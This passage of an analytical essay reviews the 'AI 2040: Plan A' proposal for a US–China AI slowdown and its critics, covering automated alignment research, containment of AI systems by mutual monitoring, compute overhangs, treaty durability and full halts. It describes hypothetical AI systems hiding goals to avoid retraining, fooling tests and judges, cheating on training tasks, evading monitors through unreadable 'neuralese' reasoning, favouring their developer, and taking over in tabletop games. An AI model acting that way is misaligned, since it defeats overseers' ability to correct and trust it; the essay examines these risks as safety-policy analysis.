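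None of the 2026 experiments shows that automated research would work in that situation. Chen's agents worked on failures that people had already identified, using tests that people had built and checked. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers can only reliably test alignment methods on systems weaker than people, whose bad behaviour is often easy to see. A system more capable than its overseers might recognise the tests, or give answers that look right to every judge. A method could then get an excellent score even if it had not made the system safe.

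Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI assistance on problems that experts can grade but non-experts can't. If non-experts with AI help often accepted wrong answers, that would be a warning that experts might later make the same mistake. Tests could also use finished research that is too recent for the models to have seen, much as Kirgis and colleagues did. No such test can include a system more capable than every expert, but researchers could at least measure how often convincing AI research turns out to be wrong.

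### Whether AI speeds up capabilities more than safety

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, worries that even well-behaved AI systems could speed up capabilities research more than the thinking needed to keep the next systems safe. Because that thinking includes how people and AI systems can cooperate, as well as alignment, he suggests research to make AI systems better at philosophy. One reply was that conflicts come mostly from people competing for limited resources, and that deals benefiting both sides would help more than philosophy. Dai answered that ideologies such as nationalism also cause wars, and that trade with Europe had not stopped Russia from invading Ukraine.

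A comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* gives a more direct reason for the worry. Companies can measure capabilities by something like revenue, whereas people have to judge alignment and may be wrong. Capabilities researchers can also recover from a failure and try again. So capabilities research may be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment. The commenter saw norms or laws to slow capabilities as the only solution. Carlsmith basically agreed, and added that restraint is extremely important even if automated alignment research succeeds.

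The trials are consistent with this worry, since agents did best where feedback was quick and took little compute. Chen and colleagues warn that harder alignment failures may appear only when an AI system has worked on a task for days. Trying 150 methods takes 75 hours of training if each needs half an hour, but 450 days of machine time if each needs three days. Companies have a commercial reason to fix failures that customers notice, but less reason to look for ones that nobody can see yet.

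In the example at the start of this section, AI systems did three quarters of the alignment research and it finished eight months early, but that assumed capabilities kept advancing at their normal pace. METR estimates that Anthropic is already improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. If AI assistance doubled the pace of capabilities progress across the whole field once useful models arrived, the two years left for alignment research would shrink to one. The research would then finish almost four months late, even at three times the speed people could manage alone.

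A slowdown could restore the lost time if it limited the use of AI for capabilities research but not for alignment research. This rule would be hard to enforce because an agent that can debug a safety experiment can also debug the training of a more powerful model.

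## The AI 2040 proposal: how a decade of delay would be used

*AI 2040: Plan A* recommends a plan by telling a year-by-year story about the future. Such a story can show whether the parts of a plan fit together, but it can't show that the plan would work. Daniel Kokotajlo, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt, Romeo Dean and Brendan Halstead wrote it and released it on July 9, 2026, according to Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* The AI Futures Project calls the plan "the least bad plan we currently know of".

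As Scott Alexander explains in Astral Codex Ten, the scenario assumes that the United States makes only good decisions, while every other country behaves as the authors think it really would, and tries to thwart America when doing so serves its interests. The assumption about the United States makes the scenario much more optimistic than a forecast, so it is little help in judging how likely a president is to propose such a deal. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says he and his coauthors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at roughly 5% to 20%. Even if they do, he puts the chance of total catastrophe at around 15%.

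Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn, whose first reaction was that the plan needed too many unlikely things to go right. Hobbhahn then decided that this mostly reflected how hard the problem is, and he still thinks the plan is good. Both reactions are reasonable, because a plan can be the best available and still be likely to fail.

The group has also run about a hundred tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies and AI systems. About ten began with an informal agreement between the United States and China to try something like Plan A, and those went much better on average. This is modest support for the plan at best, because those games started with the hardest political step already taken. Whoever played the AI systems could also decide whether they were aligned, although alignment is what the plan is supposed to achieve. The games that went wrong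 are more useful, because they show how people could waste the extra time.

### The schedule from 2027 to 2040

In the scenario, AI systems in 2027 and 2028 are more capable than today's but still need people to manage them. AI becomes the main issue of the 2028 presidential election, and in 2029 the new president makes a deal with China. Without the deal, superintelligence would arrive in 2030.

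| Years | AI progress | Main use of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2029 | Stops for about six months after the deal | Setting up inspections |
| Early 2030s | Rises under a ceiling that both countries share | Learning to control and study better models |
| From about 2035 | Stops at the level of top human experts | Alignment research, mostly by AI systems |
| 2040 | Superintelligence, soon after the handover | |

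Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek keep training models in the early 2030s, but only in data centres that both governments can inspect. Both countries are subject to the same ceiling, so neither falls behind by obeying it. Under the ceiling, developers take several years to make the remaining progress to top-expert level, which would take about a year at full speed.

Kokotajlo describes AI at that level as exactly as good as a top human expert in basically every profession, but cheaper and faster. The pause limits what the best system can do, but companies can still make more copies of it and people can still use AI more widely. The economy grows so quickly during the pause that governments decide to limit growth to about one doubling a year.

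AI 2040 proposes pausing at top-expert level to try to place the pause between useful models and dangerous ones, where the slack model favours it. AI that good should be useful for nearly any kind of alignment research and, according to AI 2040, people could still contain it. If they could not, the pause would begin too late.

The start of the schedule is harder to defend, because Kokotajlo's own median estimate is that AI systems will have completely taken over AI research by the end of 2028, a year before anyone in the scenario signs a deal. He now wishes the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to do the same. China would probably take that offer more seriously, and the slowdown would not have to wait for the negotiations. He accepts that this would help China catch up slightly.

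A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that politicians would see AI and China as a single problem by 2028, and asked why a worried government wouldn't take over the AI companies. The reader argued that the government would have the legal means and that voters might like such a simple solution. A takeover would change the alignment plan as well as the politics, because a government that ran the companies might prefer to keep their research secret.

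### Why the authors want years and not months

Once a company sees a fault, it can often fix it within weeks. Kokotajlo is more worried about faults that nobody can see. A capable AI system with the wrong goals might realise that its developers would retrain it if they found out, and so hide those goals until it no longer needed to. Researchers have no quick, reliable test for this, so they can't rely on fixing problems as they appear.

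He also expects developers to halt several times on the way to superintelligence. AI designs may change more than once, and each design may need several training runs, some of which developers will have to redo. Even if each halt is short, the delays add up to more than a few months.

Safety measures can also slow development directly. A model could pass its internal representations from one step to the next instead of writing out its reasoning for a monitor to read. Researchers call this "neuralese", and it would make hidden plans much harder to detect. Kokotajlo suggests, as an example, that neuralese might be five times as efficient. A developer who insisted on readable reasoning would then need five times as much computing power for the same result. If the available computing power doubles once a year, that is a delay of about 2.3 years. A company a few months ahead of its rivals would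 lose its lead by accepting this delay, but two countries could agree to accept it together.

More time would also let companies clean up their training data. Kokotajlo thinks some coding tasks in training are impossible to solve in the intended way, so a model earns its reward only if it cheats. Companies look for these tasks and fix or remove them, but a company in a race has more urgent work.

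These are good reasons to expect the work to take more than a few months, but they don't show that ten years is the right length for the delay. Kokotajlo thinks even ten years would probably not be enough if humans did all the research.

### From containing AI systems to trusting them

The plan therefore needs AI systems to do most of the alignment research, and at first nobody has good reason to trust them. Operators keep them in guarded data centres, where AI systems from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to people. Other teams keep trying to defeat these defences, sometimes with AI systems trained to misbehave, and the operators fix the weaknesses those teams find. Alexander admits that none of this would contain a superintelligence. Kokotajlo thinks it can work for AI systems at the level of human experts, because a person who knows the field can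 still say what the correct behaviour would have been.

Engels and colleagues found that oversight depends on the gap in capability between the overseer and the system it oversees. This gives the idea some support, since the monitors would be about as capable as the systems they monitor. But someone also has to make sure the monitors are honest, and people may struggle to keep up with the number of reports.

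While the systems are under guard, researchers try to make them honest. They change the training, see how the behaviour changes and try again, and they use interpretability to look for goals that don't show up in behaviour. They can also redesign the systems to depend more on readable reasoning. Kokotajlo is optimistic that a couple of years of well-funded work could produce AI that doesn't lie or scheme, along with a good scientific explanation of how training made it that way. He doesn't claim that it would behave well in every situation, since it would still be a neural network and might encounter one nobody had tested.

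Chen and colleagues' trial in August 2026 was a small version of this work. It went fairly well, but it dealt only with known faults that people could already test for. Nobody has comparable tests for hidden goals, so the trial is much weaker evidence that researchers could tell when a system is honest enough to be given alignment research to do.

Once the systems are honest enough, people put them to work in enormous numbers. Kokotajlo imagines a billion of them, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, and thinks they could plausibly solve the problem in a few years. At that speed, one of Soares's 25-year problems would take three months if the work were all thinking. But if a fifth of those 25 years went on experiments that nobody could speed up, or on waiting for people to check results, the problem would take a little over five years, which is about as long as the whole pause.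 Adding more copies would not shorten that time.

The researchers would look for a kind of AI that people can understand well enough to prove that it is safe, or come close. In Alexander's best case, a more mathematical kind of AI replaces today's neural networks. Kokotajlo also describes a chain of trust, in which a system that people have good reason to trust designs its successor carefully, with enough time and resources, and the successor then does the same. Sonnet 5's work on Opus 4.8 was an early test of one link in such a chain, but the two models were very close in ability.

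People would also have to decide what values to give these systems. They could design an AI system to follow government orders, to follow the general will of humanity or to search for moral truth itself. No proof about how the system works would settle which is best. Alexander expects this debate to run alongside the technical research.

If all of this succeeds, people give AI systems the final say on the most dangerous decisions. In Alexander's example, a president still makes day-to-day policy, but an AI system controls the nuclear missiles and refuses to launch them for someone attempting a coup. Kokotajlo concedes that there may be no solution reliable enough to justify this. In that case, governments can keep extending the pause instead of handing over control.

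### Why companies would have to publish their research

Under the deal, companies publish nearly everything about how they develop AI, including the design of their models, their training and alignment methods, and records of activity in the data centres they use for training. The data centres that serve customers stay private, so nobody else can read a person's conversations with a chatbot.

Kokotajlo illustrates the benefit with a recent study of bias in Claude. People asked Claude to choose between a job they cared about and a better-paid one. Claude was more likely to recommend the better-paid job, and to find papers supporting that choice, if the job was at Anthropic, Claude's developer, than if it was at OpenAI. Outsiders can detect such a bias, but only with the training records could they investigate whether Anthropic had put it there on purpose or it had appeared by accident. In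 some cases, nobody would be able to tell even then.

Publication would also let more people look for mistakes. Academics, charities and rival companies could study the same training run, and regulators could learn from their arguments. If Tan is right that companies are holding back alignment findings, outside researchers would no longer have to rediscover them. The published records would help each country check that the other was keeping to the deal.

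One of the failed tabletop exercises shows what might happen without this. Governments limited how much computing power could go into AI development but couldn't see how developers used it, so they kept tightening the limit. Few people could work with the AI systems, and the systems couldn't do much alignment research themselves. Several years passed with little progress. Then a new administration lifted the limits, developers rushed to superintelligence, and misaligned AI systems took over.

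Kokotajlo recalls something like this happening in roughly two games. That is too few to show what real governments would do, but the outcome fits the slack model because the pause delayed the research as well as the danger.

Publishing everything could also speed up capabilities, which was McCandlish's worry about releasing METR's evidence on Anthropic. The shared ceiling reduces this risk, because a developer who learns a faster method still can't use it to exceed the ceiling. Kokotajlo wants other companies and countries to catch up, since he fears what a few people could do with a monopoly on powerful AI. If the deal collapsed, however, every developer would already have the published methods.

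Another drawback is that companies might all copy the best published methods, which would make their models more alike. The models might then share more blind spots and be less useful for monitoring one another.

Some of Kokotajlo's co-authors thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough. He doesn't trust auditors that much, because companies or governments could corrupt them and they couldn't discuss what they saw with outside experts. He would still be very happy with several independent auditors who could check companies' answers against the underlying records. This compromise may matter because he thinks full publication is probably the least likely part of the plan to happen.

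### How much time the other plans would buy

AI 2040 also includes short scenarios for the alternatives. It labels the plans with the same letters Greenblatt used in 2025 but defines some of them differently. Plan B, for example, now involves a conflict with China.

| Plan | What the United States does | Time it buys for alignment |
|---|---|---|
| D | Races as fast as it can | None |
| C | Spends its lead over China on safety rules | A few months at most |
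| B | Spends its lead and sabotages Chinese AI projects | More than Plan C if the sabotage works |
| A | Agrees on a slowdown with China | About ten years, or longer if needed |
| S | Agrees on a shutdown | As long as the shutdown lasts |

Under Plan D, companies automate their research as soon as they can and put AI systems in charge of more and more of it, because each fears that someone else will do so first. Kokotajlo thinks that under these conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn against people. Any alignment research would have to keep pace with development.

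Plan C adds some safety rules, but the government can't let them delay AI development by more than its lead over China. That might be enough time to repair known faults or finish some tests, but not enough for the 2.3-year delay in the neuralese example. It also leaves little time to start again if an approach fails.

Under Plan B, the government tries to lengthen its lead by damaging China's AI programme. The time it gains depends on how well the sabotage works and how China responds. A government in such a conflict would have strong reasons to keep its research secret and to use AI for weapons. As in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, hostility between the competitors could use up much of the extra time.

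In AI 2040's versions of Plans B, C and D, the United States and China first try to negotiate, but the talks fail because the United States won't let China verify its compliance. Whether the delay lasts a few months or ten years therefore depends largely on whether each country will let the other inspect it.

Plan S, a shutdown, could provide the most time, and AI 2040 is sympathetic to it. AI 2040 prefers Plan A mainly because it doubts that a shutdown would last. A shutdown would also stop the development of the expert-level AI systems that Plan A relies on for alignment research, so people would have to do more of that research with existing models.

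### Whether people would notice a wrong answer

Soares calls the proposal the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but he still expects people and AI systems to settle on wrong answers about alignment. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, he says the right answer is probably that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like today's methods. He thinks people would continue rather than accept that answer.

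Other people at Soares's institute have told Kokotajlo that they expect the plan to fail early. They think regulators would approve AI systems that only seemed aligned, so the honest AI researchers that the rest of the plan depends on would never exist. Kokotajlo thinks this step would probably succeed if people carried out the plan very well, but he and his co-authors also consider mistaken approval the most likely way for the plan to fail. He thinks the danger is greatest in the early years of the deal and falls as regulators gain experience and outside scientists study the published research.

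The option to extend the pause helps if the research visibly falls short, but not if everyone believes a wrong answer, because nobody would then see a reason to wait. Bowkis and colleagues describe how this could happen when many apparently separate results rest on the same false assumption. Publishing the research makes it more likely that someone will question the assumption, unless the whole field shares it.

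Soares may also be right that people would ignore a warning. In one tabletop exercise, AI systems at several companies told everyone they could that the risk was high, or that they didn't think they could align the next generation, and recommended a pause. The people playing the chief executives told them to go faster. Those players were in a race, and Plan A would remove much of that pressure. Governments could also make themselves more likely to heed a warning by agreeing, before the research begins, on which results would make them stop.

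Soares does see some value in trying Plan A, because its research might produce evidence that convinces world leaders to shut down AI development, which he thinks has a better chance of working. He therefore says that trying it "doesn't look completely fatal". AI 2040 favors reaching a safe superintelligence, but its plan also allows governments to stop if the evidence is discouraging.

### Whether 2040 is too soon

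Richard Ngo, whom the AI Futures Project paid to criticise the scenario, thinks its format makes it hard to tell what the authors want. According to Mowshowitz, Ngo sees it as an optimistic forecast in which readers can't easily separate the goals from what was included for realism. The handover in 2040 might be the best future the authors can imagine, the most realistic of the good ones, or just one that people would accept.

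Ngo would prefer a far slower handover. In the scenario, alignment becomes a science in 2038, people begin to trust AI systems in 2039, and they hand them power in 2040. He argues that even if experts were convinced by then, most people would have had no chance to understand the change and consent to it. He advised removing every date after the deal, because the pace should depend on things nobody can predict, such as how the research goes and what citizens vote for. He fears that with 2040 in the title, many people will learn only that the authors want to hand power to AI by that year. Slower plans could then look unrealistic, since even people who worry about AI would seem to want rapid progress.

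Mowshowitz replies that the authors would prefer a slower handover too, and that Larsen has pointed readers to a supplement that separates what is hoped for from what is realistic. He thinks a story like this needs dates and that critics would have mocked a version without them. Alexander adds that the schedule is provisional and that the authors would recommend going slower if the risks required it. He says superintelligence follows the handover so quickly only "for narrative flow". If the trusted AI systems said they needed until 2100 to be sure, he thinks people should give them that time.

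Kokotajlo admits that the authors could have been clearer. He says to read their main recommendations as advice and nearly everything else as a prediction of what would happen if governments followed it. For example, the authors recommend sharing the wealth from AI with citizens and with people abroad. In the scenario, foreigners get less than Americans, which the authors expect but do not want.

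These replies make it fairly clear that the authors care more about solving alignment than about the year 2040, but they do less to answer Ngo's worry about how other people will interpret the date. The authors would extend the pause if the research needed longer, so a version organised around conditions, such as which tests AI systems must pass before people trust them with more power, would also fit their reasoning better.

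The dates let readers check whether each stage has enough time. Two years seems very short for going from a new science of alignment to giving AI systems control of nuclear weapons. AI systems might do a great deal of research in those two years, but people would still think at their usual speed, a point Kokotajlo makes about social change in general.

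## How long a slowdown could last, and the case for stopping altogether

AI 2040 would let governments extend the pause if alignment research needed more time. They can only do so while the pause still holds, and maintaining it gets harder every year. Governments may abandon the agreement, somebody may be training a powerful system on hidden chips, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips such a project needs. Some people who accept all this would still rather stop AI development for decades than slow it for ten years.

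### Why agreements lapse

Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that the biggest risk of going too slowly is that the agreement will collapse. START and New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted a few decades between them. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Alexander therefore wants governments to get what they need from an AI agreement within a decade or two.

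Two examples are too few to give a failure rate, and some treaties do much better. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has been in force since 1970. But even a modest yearly risk of collapse adds up, as these made-up rates show:

| Yearly chance of collapse | Chance of lasting 10 years | Chance of lasting 25 years | Chance of lasting 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 60% | 36% |
| 5% | 60% | 28% | 8% |
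| 10% | 35% | 7% | 0.5% |

At 5% a year, a plan that needs ten years will probably get them, while one that needs fifty almost certainly won't.

An AI agreement might be more durable than a nuclear one. In the interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) present, Kokotajlo points out that a country's own nuclear weapons are very unlikely to turn on it, and that a president can't easily use them to become a dictator. Powerful AI could do both kinds of harm, so each country has reasons for restraint that don't depend on its rival. He also expects hundreds of officials on both sides to be in constant contact, as American and Soviet staff were during the Second World War. But that alliance broke down soon after the common enemy was defeated, and an AI agreement could too if leaders stopped believing in the danger.

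*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario, objects that the deal has no actual decision procedures. The scenario explains how each country can watch the other's chips and threaten to destroy them, but the two governments would also need a way to settle disagreements about whether a new model is safe enough without ending the deal. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the AI 2040 authors, calls a breakdown of the deal a bigger and more underrated risk than secret projects.

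### Computing power that stays hidden

A country could also cheat while the agreement appears to hold. According to Astral Codex Ten, *AI 2040* estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing AI chips. Most are in data centres that each use as much electricity as a power plant produces. Outsiders can already find many of these, and Epoch AI's *Data Centers* estimates their size from satellite images and permits. Inspectors would trace the remaining chips through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and watch the few factories that can make new ones.

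That leaves 1.5%. The authors assume the worst case, in which a government has hidden all of it and is using it to train the most dangerous military AI possible. They calculate that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and gain a decisive advantage.

These figures come from a model and its authors' judgement, since nobody has ever run such a search. A reader of *Additional research for Plan A*, an essay by one of the authors, quotes a more detailed estimate that China could hide between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power, with 80% confidence. The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the deal and that both the hiding and the American search are competent. The 1.5% figure is just above that range, so it is fairly pessimistic, but China could hide more if it started earlier or the search were careless. According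 to the essay, the team's intuitions about secret projects differed, and substantial uncertainty remains.

The "more than a decade" estimate also depends on when the deal begins. The same author finds secret projects much more worrying if AI systems have already taken over a company's coding by then. In the scenario, the deal starts a year before that happens, but Kokotajlo expects AI systems to take over AI research before the date of the scenario's deal. If he is right and nobody acts sooner, a hidden project could start with AI systems that are far more capable researchers, and need much less than a decade.

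Hidden chips would also wear out. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement says most chips fail after about five years of use. A project that needed ten years and couldn't get replacements would have to save half its chips for later, halving the computing power it could use at any one time.

### How better algorithms shorten the time limit

In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives another reason a slowdown can't last indefinitely. As algorithms and chips improve, a system that takes a city-sized data centre to train today might one day take only the computers in a university department. Almost anyone could hide those, so two countries that don't trust each other could no longer verify a deal. He expects this within a few decades, based on the general trend rather than a calculation.

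A simple formula, again with made-up numbers, connects this problem to the hidden chips. Suppose that when the deal begins, training a dangerous system would take all the world's AI chips, and that better algorithms halve the number needed every H years. A project with a share x of the chips then has enough after:

t = H · log₂(1/x)

| Hidden share of chips | Halving every year | Halving every 2 years | Halving every 4 years |
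|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 6 years | 12 years | 24 years |
| 0.1% | 10 years | 20 years | 40 years |

Finding most of the remaining hidden chips adds four years at the fastest rate of progress, while halving the rate adds six. This is why the AI 2040 proposal tries to suppress algorithmic progress but lets computing power grow, since a secret project can copy an algorithm or invent its own but can't copy a data centre.

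The formula assumes steady progress. A reader of *Additional research for Plan A* worries about a sudden jump to a design as efficient as the human brain, which a secret project could run at many times human speed. A reply in the discussion of Mowshowitz's post argues that such jumps have been rare in designs that use much less computing power than frontier systems. Another reader estimates that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If so, most new methods would help a small hidden project very little. These points make a sudden jump less likely but can't rule one out over thirty years.

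Regulators may also find algorithms hard to control. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement gives an invented example in which an Indian company publishes a vague paper about making its chatbot smoother, and academics notice that the new model also seems smarter. The American regulator has 200 staff, a quarter of whom joined because of environmental harm from a data centre. By the time it has spoken to its Indian counterpart, companies in Europe and America have copied the method. Months later, a test suggests that models trained this way may be more inclined to scheme, and a busy president has to persuade other leaders to abandon a method that everyone now uses. The reader doubts that this kind of regulation could slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two.

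AI 2040 expects compulsory publication to help, because a company has less reason to pay for discoveries that its rivals can use immediately. But researchers like to publish, and companies have often had to let them in order to hire them. According to a reader who interviewed Romeo Dean, a co-author, Dean found this objection compelling and agreed that regulation would have to produce most of the slowdown. The plan therefore depends heavily on regulators, who look slow and overworked in the Indian example.

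### What happens to the extra chips

If computing power keeps growing during a slowdown, the accumulated supply, called a compute overhang, could produce a sudden jump in capability when the slowdown ends.

Suppose the world has one million AI chips when the deal begins, enough for AI systems doing their own research to reach superintelligence in 12 months. The deal forbids this research, but factories keep making chips, and the number doubles every year. After five years there are 32 million, used to serve customers and run approved experiments. Then the deal collapses, and developers switch them to the forbidden research. If ten times as many chips make progress five times as fast, 32 times as many make it about 11 times as fast, and reaching superintelligence takes about one month instead of 12.

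In this example, superintelligence arrives about four years later than it would have without a deal, but once the race resumes, people have only a month to notice a problem and react. That may be a good trade if researchers used the five years well. But if their work depended on studying the models that appear just before superintelligence, the deal has cut the time for it from a year to a month.

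Tom Davidson makes this case in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, where he compares the chips to flammable structures built inside a city while a fire burns at the gates. He uses AI 2040's own estimates, in which computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. If the explosion would have taken a year in 2030, it would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Algorithms that companies are forbidden to use also accumulate, because companies publish them and a cheat could start using them at once.

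A country that expects its rival to cheat under these conditions would be tempted to cheat first. Davidson adds that the overhang matters most to people who are fairly optimistic about AI. If an intelligence explosion were already 99% likely to kill everyone, speeding it up could hardly make things worse. But if the risk were only 10%, and a shortage of chips would otherwise have prevented an intelligence explosion, the stockpile could make the outcome much worse.

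The one-day figure is probably too short. A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that if an experiment takes a week to give a result, more chips won't speed it up. If 5% of the year-long explosion is spent on such waiting, the whole process takes at least 18 days, however many chips there are. Eighteen days is still far too little time for governments to negotiate a new agreement.

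### The threat to destroy the chips

Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2040, acknowledges this problem. He tells Rodriguez and Cox that if the race resumed, developers might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as they would have had without the deal. He wants the slowdown to be reversible, which means destroying the data centres built since the deal if the deal fails.

Each country would therefore put its data centres within the other's reach. In Forethought's description of the scenario, nearly all American data centres are in Mongolia and the Chinese ones are in Canada. Each country's chips also stop working unless the other country keeps sending them encrypted messages. If either side cheats, the other stops the messages and bombs the sites. The authors call this mutually assured compute destruction. Both countries store some chips in proportion to what they owned before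 the deal, so that destroying the rest would roughly restore the old balance.

Davidson doubts that this would work in time. Inspectors might need days to confirm that a country was cheating, and by then the intelligence explosion could be over, or the country could have moved copies of its best models elsewhere. It could also have disabled the shutdown mechanism and sent troops to defend the sites. The arrangement gets more complicated if Europe or another power catches up, because the United States might have to rely on China to destroy European data centres.

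He is most worried that if one country cheated, the other would decide not to act. Under nuclear deterrence, fear of retaliation keeps both sides from attacking. Here the same fear could keep China from enforcing the deal against the United States, since destroying American data centres would mean losing its own. Factories and robots would also have to be destroyed, or the cheat could quickly rebuild, so enforcement would destroy most of both economies. Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against limits on its chip exports, and the pressure against an arrangement like this would be far greater.

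Davidson suggests that highly reliable AI systems could detect a violation and destroy the data centres without waiting for a human decision. This might make the threat more believable, but people who had not yet solved alignment would be letting AI systems decide whether to bomb most of the world's industry.

His criticism implies that the safety of the AI 2040 proposal depends on a threat that governments would have very strong reasons not to carry out. It doesn't show that the proposal is worse than having no deal, and he still sympathises with the plan.

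### Limiting chips instead of algorithms

In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a contributor to the scenario prefers a variant called Plan A*. Governments would severely restrict the supply of chips but let algorithms improve. That improvement would be slower because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. The contributor thinks this would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases, but gives no calculation for the range.

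| | AI 2040 proposal | Plan A* | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | New algorithms and the capability of the best models | The supply of chips | Training of more capable models and, in some versions, chip-making |
| What continues | Growth in computing power | Algorithmic progress, more slowly | Use of existing AI |
| How long it might hold | About ten years, or longer if needed | 15–30 years | More than 25 years, if supporters get their way |
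| How it ends | People hand over to AI systems they trust, or the deal fails and the new chips are destroyed | Better algorithms make up for the missing chips, or governments allow more chips | People meet a standard of safety, or the agreement fails |

Plan A* leaves much less computing power to release if the deal collapses. *Additional research for Plan A* concedes that Plan A* may also be easier to enforce, because inspectors can count chips and close factories but can't easily tell what a researcher has thought of.

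But letting algorithms improve has two drawbacks. A secret project could steal or rediscover them, so its hidden chips would be sufficient sooner. Developers short of chips would also be more tempted by efficient designs whose reasoning people can't read. With plenty of chips, they could run larger models that write out their reasoning, which Davidson considers a major advantage of the AI 2040 proposal. He suggests developing algorithms that only work on a large scale, and designing them together with special chips so that they run badly on the hardware a thief is likely to have, though nobody knows how well that would work.

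### A complete halt

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted an international agreement in 2025 for a halt much like Plan S, the shutdown in AI 2040. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the computation used in any training run, track AI chips and ban research that brings superintelligence closer. People could keep using existing AI applications. The draft sets no end date, and the halt would last until development could continue without risking catastrophe.

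A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement would go further and have governments dismantle the chip industry. They would destroy many existing chips, the most advanced factories and the machines that equip them, and split up the teams that know how to build them. The reader expects that if the agreement later failed, developers would need 10 to 20 years to rebuild the industry and train cutting-edge systems again. The halt could therefore outlast the agreement, which is a strong answer to the worry that treaties lapse.

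One AI 2040 author replies that stopping altogether might be as good as Plan A or better, but that it would make a secret project more valuable. A hundred thousand hidden chips would matter little in a world with billions of AI workers, but could give a country a great advantage if nobody else had any. The author imagines that in 2040, talks on restarting AI are dragging on while a secret project has found algorithms 10 to 100 times as efficient and is only a few years from automating its research.

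The reader thinks that countries frightened enough to destroy their own chip industries wouldn't want a secret AI project, and that spies would probably discover one anyway and other countries would bomb it. Even if the project succeeded, its AI would find few robots and data centres to take over, whereas under the AI 2040 proposal it could seize a huge robot economy. Another commenter objects that frightened governments would agree on a lower limit and still gain by secretly exceeding it. That objection applies to every design, so it doesn't favour the AI 2040 proposal over a halt. The two seem to handle secret projects about equally well, because a halt makes hidden chips more valuable but leaves less for a hidden AI to use.

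### Whether to restrict publication

A halt on training wouldn't necessarily stop people from discovering more efficient algorithms with pencil and paper or small computers. One critic in the same discussion wants governments to restrict what AI researchers publish and teach, arguing that most progress has come from people giving away their discoveries. Google, for example, published the research behind the transformer, on which OpenAI and Anthropic built their businesses. The United States has restricted publication on military radar since the Second World War, and has even stricter rules for nuclear weapons. Under the critic's proposal, only people with security clearances would work on advanced AI, and Chinese officials would be present in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones.

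This is almost the opposite of AI 2040's rule that companies must publish nearly everything. Kokotajlo is open to the idea if it has enough political support, but he worries that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and safety cases. If Bowkis and colleagues are right that many results can share one false assumption, a small group of researchers with security clearances might be less likely to notice that assumption than scientists worldwide.

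Another commenter raises a more serious objection, that researchers in this secret system might discover how to build superintelligence with very little computing power. The American and Chinese governments would then both know the method, and either could use it without the other finding out. Inspections could no longer enforce the deal, so it would last only if both governments feared AI enough to refuse to use the method even if their rival might. That is a much stricter requirement than being willing to sign the deal.

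The critic accepts that this would be very bad news, and puts the chance of human extinction within three years at 95% even if only the two governments had the method. The restrictions would still have delayed the discovery. Publishing a method is also dangerous, because nobody can make it secret again and people might use it to improve models they have already downloaded. A compromise would be to publish safety tests and training records but keep the most efficient algorithms secret, though researchers often can't explain the tests and records without revealing the algorithms.

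### What people would do with the extra decades

The best case for a very long halt is that the world may become better at handling AI. One supporter hopes for as much progress towards democracy and peace in the next hundred years as Europe has made since 1926, with the great powers getting along as France and Germany do today. An AI 2040 author replies that a deal is much less beneficial if people don't use the time to develop and deploy AI. Other catastrophes could happen during the halt, which is why the models of optimal delay usually favour decades at most.

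Researchers in agent foundations need few chips, so they could keep working throughout a halt. But research that needs stronger models would not benefit from the delay until the halt ended.

Other supporters of a halt would use the time to make people more intelligent by biological or technical means. One of them thinks we may be as far from understanding alignment as the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon. The argument is that if everyone's IQ were about 45 points lower, nobody would have noticed the danger of superintelligence, so people with 45 points more might see solutions that nobody can imagine now. A gain of 45 points would make an average person about as intelligent as the top one in 740 people today.

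Kokotajlo thinks a change on that scale is almost impossible within 30 years and would take at least about 40, because most people would first have to see a generation of enhanced children grow up. He also doubts it would make people more careful. Many of the people racing to build superintelligence at OpenAI and Anthropic are already very intelligent, and enhanced researchers might build it faster.

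A small group of exceptional researchers might be enough to speed up the serial part of alignment work, but producing them through genetic enhancement would take a long time. A researcher who once proposed editing the genes of adults now calls that proposal very overoptimistic without major breakthroughs, but thinks it quite likely that changing the genes passed on to children will work within the next couple of decades. If that takes 20 years and the first children need another 25 to become researchers, the halt has to last 45 years. The chance of it lasting that long is 40% if the yearly risk of collapse is 2%, and 10% if the risk is 5%. Enhancement is therefore a reason to want a very long halt, but it doesn't help if the halt is likely to fail after twenty years.

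### Whether a halt has an exit

According to Mowshowitz, AI 2040 argues that a halt would be unlikely to last and that it would be hard to get governments to accept one. Under the paper's own proposal, people get cheaper goods, new medicines and a share of the wealth from AI while they wait, which gives voters a reason to keep the deal. A halt would require them to give up most of this for decades because of a danger they might never see. But a country that had dismantled its chip factories couldn't easily reverse that decision, so a halt might survive weak political support for longer than AI 2040 suggests.

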